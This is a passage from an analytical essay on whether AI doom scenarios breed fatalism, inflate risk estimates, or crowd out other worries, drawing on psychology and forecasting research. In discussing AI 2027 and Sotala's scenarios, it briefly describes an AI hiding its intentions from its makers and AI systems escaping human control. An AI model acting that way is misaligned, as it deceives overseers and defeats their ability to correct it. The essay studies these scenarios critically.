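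Eight years later, Torres sounds much gloomier in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026). The title comes from a political scientist's answer when asked, in about 2017, how he was doing, and Torres adds that the world's predicament has only worsened since then. Torres uses the term "existential mood" for a shared outlook that takes for granted certain answers to questions about extinction: whether it could happen, how likely and how near it is, what might cause it, and whether it is inevitable in the long run. New doom scenarios would affect such a mood most directly by adding causes, and may or may not also make extinction seem inevitable.

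People have believed in inevitable extinction before. In the 1850s physicists realised that, under the second law of thermodynamics, the Earth would one day become uninhabitable, and hopelessness spread among intellectuals. Torres quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1903 that all human achievement must end up beneath "the debris of a universe in ruins". Russell believed that humanity was doomed in the end, but he still spent much of his old age campaigning against nuclear weapons to stop it from dying early. He was only one man, though, and an unusually energetic one, and his example would be less comforting to people who expect the end within ten years.

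Freitas-Groff published a friendlier reply, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, in 2018. He admired Pinker and thought the two sides should not be far apart. He answered the worry about false alarms by pointing out that Pinker himself wants people to talk about nuclear weapons, so Pinker must think there is a safe way to do it. Scaring people about one enemy's arsenal may start an arms race, while talk of gradual disarmament should not, and Freitas-Groff saw no reason why people couldn't discuss AI with similar care. He thought the argument about scarce resources assumed its own conclusion, because AI deserves resources if and only if the danger is serious.

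He was less dismissive of Pinker's worry about morale. He had seen a few people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, neglect things like animal welfare and ordinary good manners, supposedly to get more done for the long term. He thought this was rare. It also differs from fatalism, since these people neglected the present out of strong concern for the future.

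His main defence was that AI safety researchers weren't "moaning about doom". When he had suggested the previous summer that they tell more people about the risk, they objected strongly because they thought hyperbole about AI could do great damage. That was a good answer in 2018, but advocates can't use it now, because Yudkowsky and Soares have since written a bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Hubinger has publicly posted his odds of extinction. Advocates now have to argue that publicity does more good than harm, which their predecessors didn't need to do because they wanted so little publicity.

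Not everyone on their side liked Torres's approach either. One commenter in an online discussion of the critique, *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, called it an excellent essay on common fallacies about existential risk, but too uncharitable for the public, and thought Pinker was mostly on their side. Robbins (2026) gives this view some support in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observing that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

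Davidson and Kemp draw the most useful distinction, between "doomists", who present a climate catastrophe as imminent and unavoidable, and "risk realists", who present it as one possible future that people should try to avoid. They complain that critics lump the two together, and they expect doomist messages to produce far more fatalism than realist ones. They also see no strong evidence that thinking about extreme risks inevitably leads to apathy. This last claim is rather weak, since Pinker could be right even if such thinking led to apathy only one time in five. But their distinction does move the argument from how many scenarios people hear about to how writers present them.

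They think worst cases are worth studying because a government that looks only at moderate warming may badly underestimate the harm from doing nothing. But like Pinker, they fear that talk of catastrophe can set off what they call a "stomp reflex", in which governments resort to authoritarian emergency powers. They want anyone who discusses these scenarios to guard against it.

### Making scenarios testable

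Pinker also complained that nothing limits the number of doom scenarios. Advocates can answer that a writer who wants the public to take a scenario seriously should give a mechanism, a probability, and an observation that would count against it. Few published scenarios include all three.

The paperclip maximiser illustrates a mechanism and little else. No serious researcher expects the world to end in paperclips. People who worry about AI mostly use the example to make a point about goals, and Singal notes that they cite it to show that a machine could kill everyone without malice. In this it resembles climate fiction, which Davidson and Kemp say can lead people to question assumptions they didn't know they had, without predicting anything. But someone who finds the paperclips in a list of ways AI could kill us can't easily tell that they are an illustration.

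The claim about goals is easier to test than the story. If very capable systems reliably did what their makers intended, even in unfamiliar situations, that would count against the claim.

Manipulation is a better scenario in this respect, because researchers can measure how persuasive AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If the systems had done no better than a leaflet, the scenario would have looked much weaker. But the experiment supports only one early step in the scenario, and winning a donation is still far from controlling what a whole country believes. Some of the persuasion may also have come from good arguments, which most people wouldn't call manipulation.

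*AI 2027* has the merit of giving dates. Pinker notes that its authors called 2027 the most likely year when they published it in April 2025, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the ending he quotes, almost everyone dies in mid-2030. If people are still alive in 2031, that ending will have been wrong as written. Other parts are much harder to check. The AI in the story hides its intentions until its makers believe they have solved alignment, so an AI that behaved perfectly would fit the story as well as one that didn't. The authors may be right that a dangerous AI would behave like this, but then they need some other way to tell it from a safe one, such as examining the system's internal workings. Otherwise, good behaviour would never count as evidence against their story.

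Probabilities are the weakest part of the case for discipline. Davidson and Kemp want people to study catastrophes, yet they are nearly as critical of the existing estimates as Pinker is. Ord gave climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of directly causing extinction or collapse. They object that he actually considered a much narrower question, whether it would make every inch of land uninhabitable, and that nobody could repeat his method, which they call "eye-balling".

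They have more confidence in organised forecasting, but only for precise questions about the next year or so. They found no strong evidence that forecasters beat random guessing over decades, and nobody knows whether forecasters can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.0001%. Two results they report show how unreliable the numbers are. In one exercise, superforecasters put the chance that climate change would be a cause of human extinction by 2100 at around 1%. In another, superforecasters gave 1% for extinction from all causes. Taken together, those figures would leave almost no risk from AI, nuclear war and engineered viruses.

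Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". Torres has more faith in the experts, and cites an informal survey in which their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. That doesn't seem a strong reason to prefer their number, because the survey was informal and the respondents had chosen to work on the subject. A published probability may be inaccurate, but it is still useful because other people can see when its author changes it and ask why.

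A rigorous method can also miss a catastrophe. Anyone can check and repeat the calculations in William Nordhaus's model, the best-known economic model of climate change. But Davidson and Kemp point out that the model can't produce a permanent economic collapse, because it assumes that workers will keep getting more productive and that everyone will have a job. So a demand for discipline could favour scenarios that existing models can handle over the most dangerous ones.

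Pinker should welcome some of this. He told Alexander in his September letter that he too values bets as a way of finding the truth, as long as people can verify the predictions. People can bet on the earlier steps of a scenario, even though nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

In his reply to Pinker's letter, Alexander claimed to have passed a test of that kind. In 2022, AI models still failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Alexander had predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they wouldn't. The next model, GPT-4, solved the sum easily.

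Alexander uses this record against Pinker's argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity. He agrees that AI systems are better at some tasks than at others, but argues that each generation has improved at nearly all of them together. He cites research in which one common factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He also recalls the argument, from a 2017 joke paper, that no machine could ever be larger than a human because "size" has no single meaning. He replies that a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure.

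This is a good argument that AI will keep becoming more capable, but it doesn't address the worry about fatalism. Pinker could accept it and still think that telling people they have a one in five chance of being killed by AI will make them give up. Alexander supports safety research and a slowdown, which shows that a person can hold such an estimate without becoming a fatalist, but his readers may not all respond as he does.

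Requiring a mechanism and a test for each scenario has the same limit. It might reduce the number of scenarios in circulation, but those that remained would be more believable and probably more frightening.

### Fatalism among the advocates

If repeated exposure to doom scenarios makes people give up, the effect should appear first among those who write them. Some of the evidence from within the field is awkward for the advocates. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy in a post. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem and that, since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He was evasive about whether he was joking, but few readers took the post as only a joke.

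Despite the post's title, Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to stop working. He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving), so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. The second improvement would save far more lives on average, since it raises the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points rather than by one in a million. But someone who thinks only the first is possible can still feel that the work is worth doing.

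Yudkowsky was nearly fatalistic about the outcome, and looked for a reason to make an effort that didn't depend on expecting to succeed. This may work for people who already care a great deal about the problem, but it seems unlikely to persuade a newspaper reader to give up free time.

In August 2025 *The Atlantic* reported growing fatalism among people who warn about AI. Soares told the magazine that he wasn't putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. But he and Yudkowsky published their book the following month, so he had apparently not given up on stopping AI. A researcher who asked only about his savings would have wrongly concluded that he had.

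Other advocates disliked the tone, the forecast or both. Within days of Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing hand, and Ladish wanted people to look for ways humanity might survive and work towards them. Two months later, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that the danger was serious but thought Yudkowsky was much too confident of disaster. More recently, in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) said at Thanksgiving that he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed", and for the growing number of people joining the fight.

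People's doubt that they can make a difference may be a bigger problem than gloomy forecasts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article includes the remark that most people "can't do anything at all" to change the course of AI, and suggests that the movement needs a much broader base.

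People who see no ordinary way to help don't always give up. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written online about existential risks from AI. PauseAI, a campaign group on whose forum he had reportedly posted, condemned the attack. If he carried it out because he feared AI, he overreacted terribly, but he had not concluded that action was pointless.

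The advocates the public hears from are a poor sample for judging how many people give up. A researcher who decided in 2022 that the work was hopeless and took a job at a bank would have no reason to answer Yudkowsky, publish a newsletter or talk to *The Atlantic*.

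## Whether listing more scenarios inflates the estimated danger

Pinker's remark that people who can imagine more disasters will think disaster more likely concerns step 2 of the critics' argument. Psychologists have studied this claim since the 1970s, mostly by asking about everyday matters such as illness and cars that won't start. Talks on AI risk raise some people's estimates of the danger, as Kestin and Soares found at Harvard (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). But a speaker offers arguments as well as scenarios, so the rise doesn't show that the number of scenarios matters.

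### The unpacking effect

People tend to give an event a higher probability when its possible causes are listed separately, which is called the unpacking effect. In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. Other students put heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and all other natural causes at 33%, which adds up to 73%. The two figures should have matched, because the questions differed only in how the researchers had divided up natural causes.

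The theory's explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the parts of a hypothesis A tends to raise its support, s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose a reader's support for "catastrophe this century" is 1 and her support for "no catastrophe" is 9, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If an article full of scenarios doubles the first figure, her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the article also describes ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, and this doubles the second figure, her estimate returns to 10%.

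Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that breaking the alternative into specific possibilities lowers the estimate. The effect can therefore reduce estimates of danger as well as raise them, and a writer who worries about it could give equal space to how disasters might not happen. But an article about how AI could kill us all naturally lists only the ways disaster could happen.

Two of their other findings suggest that extinction is an unusually bad subject for this kind of judgement. The effect was stronger when people estimated probabilities than when they estimated frequencies, and nobody can think of extinction as so many cases in a thousand. It was also stronger when the evidence fitted several possibilities, as the Hugging Face attack does by fitting both a story about AI systems escaping control and one about crippling cyberattacks.

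People might take a list as a hint, inferring from a researcher's mention of cancer that cancer is common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The digit was random, so people had no reason to take it as a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Doctors made the same kind of error when they considered possible diagnoses for an emergency patient.

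The rise from 58% to 73%, however, is limited evidence of how a list affects newspaper readers, because it came from adding up separate answers. A newspaper reader sees the whole list and forms one impression, and later work suggests that a list inside a single question has a smaller effect. Psychologists have even found that listing atypical examples can lower an estimate, so someone who hears about the paperclip scenario first might end up less worried about AI than someone who hears only that AI could be dangerous.

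### Causes that people leave out

A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of the ways a system can go wrong. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and one for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

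Other groups saw a tree with three of the branches missing. If they had noticed the gaps, they would have moved the missing failures into "all other problems". They moved only some of them:

| Group and missing branches | Expected share for "other" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

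The students whose tree had no branch for the ignition or starting system blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but did only somewhat better. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly describes people who knew more about a subject as less biased but still not adjusting fully for what was missing.

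*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which people who saw a shortened fault tree also judged the overall chance of a car failing to start to be lower. This is fairly direct evidence for step 2, since the total depended on how many causes the researchers displayed. But it is just as much a warning about short lists. A government that has thought only about nuclear war may underestimate the total danger, like a driver who has checked only the battery. Specialists can make the same mistake, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* counts fault trees among the field's techniques.

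The amount of detail within a branch made little difference, but when the researchers presented the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, people thought those problems accounted for about 30% more failures. If the same is true of doom scenarios, dividing one scenario into two with separate headings would raise the estimated danger more than describing it at greater length. However, the details in a car diagram are dull, and gruesome details may have more effect.

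### "And" and "or"

The unpacking effect is easy to confuse with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would break off diplomatic relations. Their estimates were higher than those of a second group, who considered only a break in relations, for whatever reason. The two groups' estimates can't all have been right, because relations break off in every case where both events happen.

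Each detail added to a story, like the drones in *AI 2027*, can only make that story less likely. But adding another scenario to a list makes it more likely that at least one of them will happen, unless the list already covered it. So a reader is right to think that at least one of ten catastrophes is more likely to happen than the first alone. An article that tells ten detailed stories, however, can lead her to overestimate the probability of each story, and then of the whole list.

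Freitas-Groff took Pinker's complaint about easily imagined scenarios to be about the conjunction fallacy. He replied that scholars of catastrophic risk are well aware of it, and that people in AI safety follow research on forecasting to avoid such errors. That may protect the scholars' own estimates, but not those of readers who have never studied forecasting.

### Ten scenarios at 2%

Suppose an article describes ten catastrophes and a reader gives each a 2% chance of happening this century. If the ten are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. Someone who had dismissed each scenario because 2% is small ought to find 18% alarming.

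The total is very sensitive to small errors in each estimate, however. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% danger from a 0.2% danger by intuition, and if each scenario's probability is really 0.2%, the total is only about 2%. People's errors also tend to inflate the total. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Botulism, for instance, killed about two Americans a year, but people's average estimate was 183.

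The scenarios may also overlap. If all ten are versions of one event, the chance that at least one happens is no higher than the chance of that event, however many versions writers produce. Scenarios can overlap partly, by sharing a first step. Suppose every scenario begins with AI systems escaping human control, which has a 5% chance, and each of the ten then has a 40% chance of following. Each scenario still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens can't exceed 5%.

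| Assumption about the ten scenarios | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 18% |
| Independent, 0.2% each | 2% |
| 2% each, all requiring the same 5% event | 5% |
| Ten versions of one 2% event | 2% |

Engineers worry about hidden links of this kind because they can disable several safeguards at once. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The link made disaster more likely because all five systems had to fail for it to happen. In a list of catastrophes where any one would be enough, a shared cause makes the total risk lower than it looks.

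Published lists of AI catastrophes probably overlap a good deal. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* observes that several already exist, and they divide the subject differently. Yampolskiy's taxonomy, for example, sorts dangerous AI by whether it becomes dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause is internal or external. Other writers sort by what the AI does. The same catastrophe can appear in both kinds of list, so a reader who has seen both may count it twice.

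### Many routes to disaster

Advocates have a good reason to describe more than one scenario. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), a series of blog posts, argues that the danger is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several possible pathways could be sufficient. Sotala was replying to critics, who often present AI risk as a chain of unlikely events in which an AI has to escape from its makers, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anyone notices. If the danger is disjunctive, refuting one scenario would do little to refute the overall risk, and people who want to control AI would have to deal with every pathway.

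One post in the series sets out four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans. Sotala said these were not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Because of this overlap, nobody should add up the four probabilities. In a later chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe with a smaller advantage, without being able to dominate the world. The slow erosion of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes is more clearly a separate route, because it would remain possible even if no AI could ever seize power.

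How much a refutation lowers the estimated risk depends on which part of the argument it removes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models are both simplifications. A disaster might happen if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds. If C₁ and C₂ each have a 30% chance, C₃ has a 2% chance, and all three are independent, the total risk is about 11%. Ruling out C₃ lowers it only to 9%, while ruling out C₁ lowers it to 2%.

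In some of his objections, Pinker tries to rule out a C₁. If he is right that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate, many AI takeover scenarios become less likely at once, including ones nobody has written yet. Sotala's answer works much better against a critic who attacks only one silly scenario. It also requires each pathway to be realistic. In an online discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, one commenter complained that Sotala had left out many things that would have to happen first. Ten routes that each depend on five unlikely steps may add up to very little probability.

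Public arguments about AI don't often give several independent lines of reasoning for the same conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Only 118 of 1,943 conclusions, about 6%, rested on more than one chain of reasoning. Pessimistic conclusions used slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. Yampolskiy's case that superintelligence can't be controlled was a single nested argument, whereas the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave three parallel arguments that the catastrophic risks are overstated.

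The premise counts don't show that the pessimists' conclusions are less likely to be true. Some premises add support to a step, so the conclusion doesn't require all of them to be true. Podcast guests may also argue more loosely than they would in writing.

### Inflation or correction

If a reader raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 8% after reading about ten scenarios, the rise is compatible with both the critics' view that the list inflated her estimate and the advocates' view that it corrected her estimate by showing her real dangers she had overlooked.

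Estimates for causes of death can be checked against actual figures. According to *Facts vs. Fears*, disease accounted for about 92% of American deaths, so unpacking natural causes brought the students' estimate closer to the truth, from 58% to 73%. But their estimate for unnatural causes was already too high, at 32% for the single category when the true figure is about 8%. When the researchers divided that category into accidents, homicides and the rest, the students gave it 53%.

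Listing doom scenarios improves people's estimates of the danger only if those estimates were too low to begin with, and Pinker and the advocates disagree about whether they were.

Researchers could still use the way an estimate rises to help tell inflation from correction. A rise suggests inflation if it comes from splitting one scenario into two without adding any information, or if it is as large for a scenario that specialists consider impossible as for one they take seriously. If readers were correcting their estimates, their allowance for "something else" should shrink as they learned about particular dangers, and their total should rise only when they met a kind of danger they hadn't allowed for.

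An example from Slovic and colleagues favours the critics. An engineer wants to show that it is safe to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed, so he lists the ways radioactivity could escape and explains why each is improbable. His listeners may think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." If they heard only reasons for reassurance and became more afraid, it would be hard to call that a correction. The engineer is imaginary, though. In their real example, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, soon regretted telling the public about remote risks.

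A direct test would randomly assign people to read one, five or ten catastrophe scenarios in texts of equal length, then ask them for a single estimate of the overall danger. Another group would read an equally long list of ways the catastrophes might be averted. The car and causes-of-death studies used fairly similar methods, but students judging a car's faults have no reason to be frightened, and fear may change how people respond to a list.

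### How the question changes the answer

Any test of this kind relies on the probabilities that people state, and these are very unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

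The test changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the new format made the difference. The ten examples ranged from a coin toss to the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States, and they may have led people to think in very small numbers. A question that asks for a percentage may lead people to give higher estimates, since few would think of writing 0.00001%. In the online discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still change an estimate a hundredfold.

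The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when people estimate familiar dangers. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. The researchers told other participants that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. These participants answered 4,800 on average, or 6 per 100,000 cases.

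Surveys of specialists can at least measure such effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked half the respondents how likely AI was to reach a milestone by a given year, and the other half by what year the chance of reaching it would hit a given level. The two versions should give the same forecasts, so any gap between them comes from how the question was worded.

The effect of a longer list looks small compared with the factor of 750,000 between people's answers of 5% to one question and 1 in 15 million to another. If a set of scenarios raised a reader's estimate by 30%, as splitting a branch did in the car study, an estimate of 5% would become 6.5%. That is hardly enough to turn a hopeful person into a fatalist, though the effect could be larger for someone who had never thought about extinction before. People whose answers vary so widely may not have a settled belief about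 extinction at all, and researchers who want to know how the scenarios affected them would learn more by asking how they had voted or what they had given to charity.

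## Whether worry about AI displaces worry about other dangers

If people have a limited capacity for worry, a person who becomes frightened of AI could do less about climate change without giving up on anything. Pinker assumed such a limit when he counted anxiety as part of humanity's finite budget. Psychologists have studied the idea mainly with climate change, and had an unusually good chance to test it in 2020, when Covid became a new worry for most of the world within a few weeks.

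### Worry, attention and money

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding the Disconnect on Global Warming*, the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term "finite pool of worry" in 1991, and Elke Weber later applied it to the environment. Weber (2006) warned in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* that campaigners should take care when raising concern about global warming, because they could displace concern about other important risks.

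Some of the early evidence came from an experiment with farmers in Argentina, which Weber (2010) describes in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change*. The farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about the country's politics, the weather and climate, the cost of their supplies, and the price their crops would fetch. In a second scenario, they faced the same planting decisions but with a forecast of a bad season. They then worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk was the same.

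The result is suggestive, but the farmers rated all four worries together, so a farmer who wanted to show that the weather now mattered most could have rated politics lower without being any less worried about it. Weber also points to the financial crisis. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009. But a recession, unlike a warning about AI, also makes people less willing to pay for climate measures.

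It isn't obvious why worry should have a limit. A parent can worry about a sick child, the mortgage and a war on the same evening. Attention is scarcer, since nobody can read two articles at once, and Weber points out that people can't save or borrow it as they can money. Still, people can spend more of the day on the news when there is more to fear. Money is more strictly limited, and so is political time, since a parliament can't spend the same afternoon on two bills. Warnings about AI could therefore take money or political time away from climate work even if nobody worried less about the climate.

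People may also become less willing to act before they become less worried. Weber found that farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to take one precaution, such as irrigating their land or fixing crop prices in advance, and then stop. She calls this the single action bias, and suggests that the first step relieves the worry. If the bias also applies across dangers, someone who signs a petition about AI might feel that she has done enough and skip a climate march. But Weber's examples all concern several precautions against one danger, and some of the farmers may have needed only one.

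### What happened when Covid arrived

In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked 2,777 people in the UK about climate change in April 2019. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. If worry came from a finite pool, the pandemic should have made them less concerned about the climate.

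Views of how serious climate change was hardly changed. Three of the four measures showed no significant difference. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Overall, 55% said climate change was a bigger threat to the future of the world than Covid, and 33% said Covid was the bigger threat. In the UK, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose Covid.

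There was a lot of climate news between the two surveys, including school strikes and the Australian wildfires, which may have cancelled out an effect of the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard about those events were no more likely to have changed their minds. A more serious limitation is that most of the questions were about beliefs, and people can still believe that climate change is serious while hardly ever thinking about it. The researchers' count of British tweets suggests that many did. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

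Sisco, Constantino and colleagues tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). Their poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports about 15,000 survey responses collected from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, and another 5,000 from a representative American sample. The researchers also counted topics in 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

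As Covid cases rose, people thought less about climate change, and Twitter users and journalists wrote less about it. But worry about climate change rose very slightly, according to the regression tables in the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, and worry about the economy rose several times as steeply. Worry about terrorism increased too, according to the poster, but the effect in the tables is practically zero. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to Covid, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. So a new danger seems to draw attention away from unrelated dangers and towards related ones.

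The researchers sum up their results as "worry begets worry", which somewhat overstates the evidence. In all three countries, people who worried more about Covid were more supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax. In the American sample, they also reported doing more about the climate, such as giving to environmental groups or writing to officials. But some people worry about everything, and they would produce this pattern even if neither worry affected the other. When the same person became more worried about Covid, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. This is better evidence, though a bad month could raise both worries.

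Other researchers have read similar data as support for the finite pool of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, found fewer tweets about climate change when Covid cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter and wildfires had burned a larger area of the United States. Limited attention could explain this drop even if people were just as worried about climate change. It is harder for limited attention to explain why the climate tweets from those times were also less fearful and angry, though the people still tweeting about climate may not have been typical. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of the stresses on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

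On balance, evidence from the pandemic counts against a finite pool of worry and in favour of a limit on attention. The pandemic was a much stronger test of whether one worry displaces another than a month of posts about AI, since Covid was killing people and keeping many others at home. If it barely lowered concern about the climate, an article about superintelligence probably won't lower it much either. The comparison is weaker for readers who believe that AI will kill everyone, because people expected the pandemic to end and could plan to return to climate change afterwards.

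### Existential and immediate harms from AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the closest experiment on AI, which tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi ran it three times, with a total of 10,800 different people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

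Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

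The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would look true by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if none were.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
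|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
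| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised people's fear of existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative, a fall of 0.42 in expected impact in the second study. This is the project's best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed the threshold. But the third study was larger and did not replicate it. Its figures imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight fall among Americans but not with one as large as in the second study.

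In the third study, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is surprising given that existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps they hadn't tried very hard to imagine such a catastrophe.

This is good evidence on Hoes and Gilardi's question, which differs slightly from Pinker's. They compared two kinds of harm from AI, and a frightening story about AI may well make everything about AI seem more dangerous without doing the same for climate change or nuclear weapons. The earlier studies included questions about the importance of other societal issues and about signing a petition, but the article's main text gives no results for them. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away,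 so the experiments didn't measure the effect of months of such headlines or what people do with their money. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### The charge of distraction

In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She argues that talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way for executives to avoid addressing the harms their products were already causing.

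Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, thinks people should generally assume that claims of one worry displacing another are false. In his view, learning about a new AI danger doesn't usually make the others seem less frightening, and he took the Zurich experiments as confirmation. He makes exceptions for politics, where there may be room for only one concern, and for cases where people have to divide a fixed sum of money.

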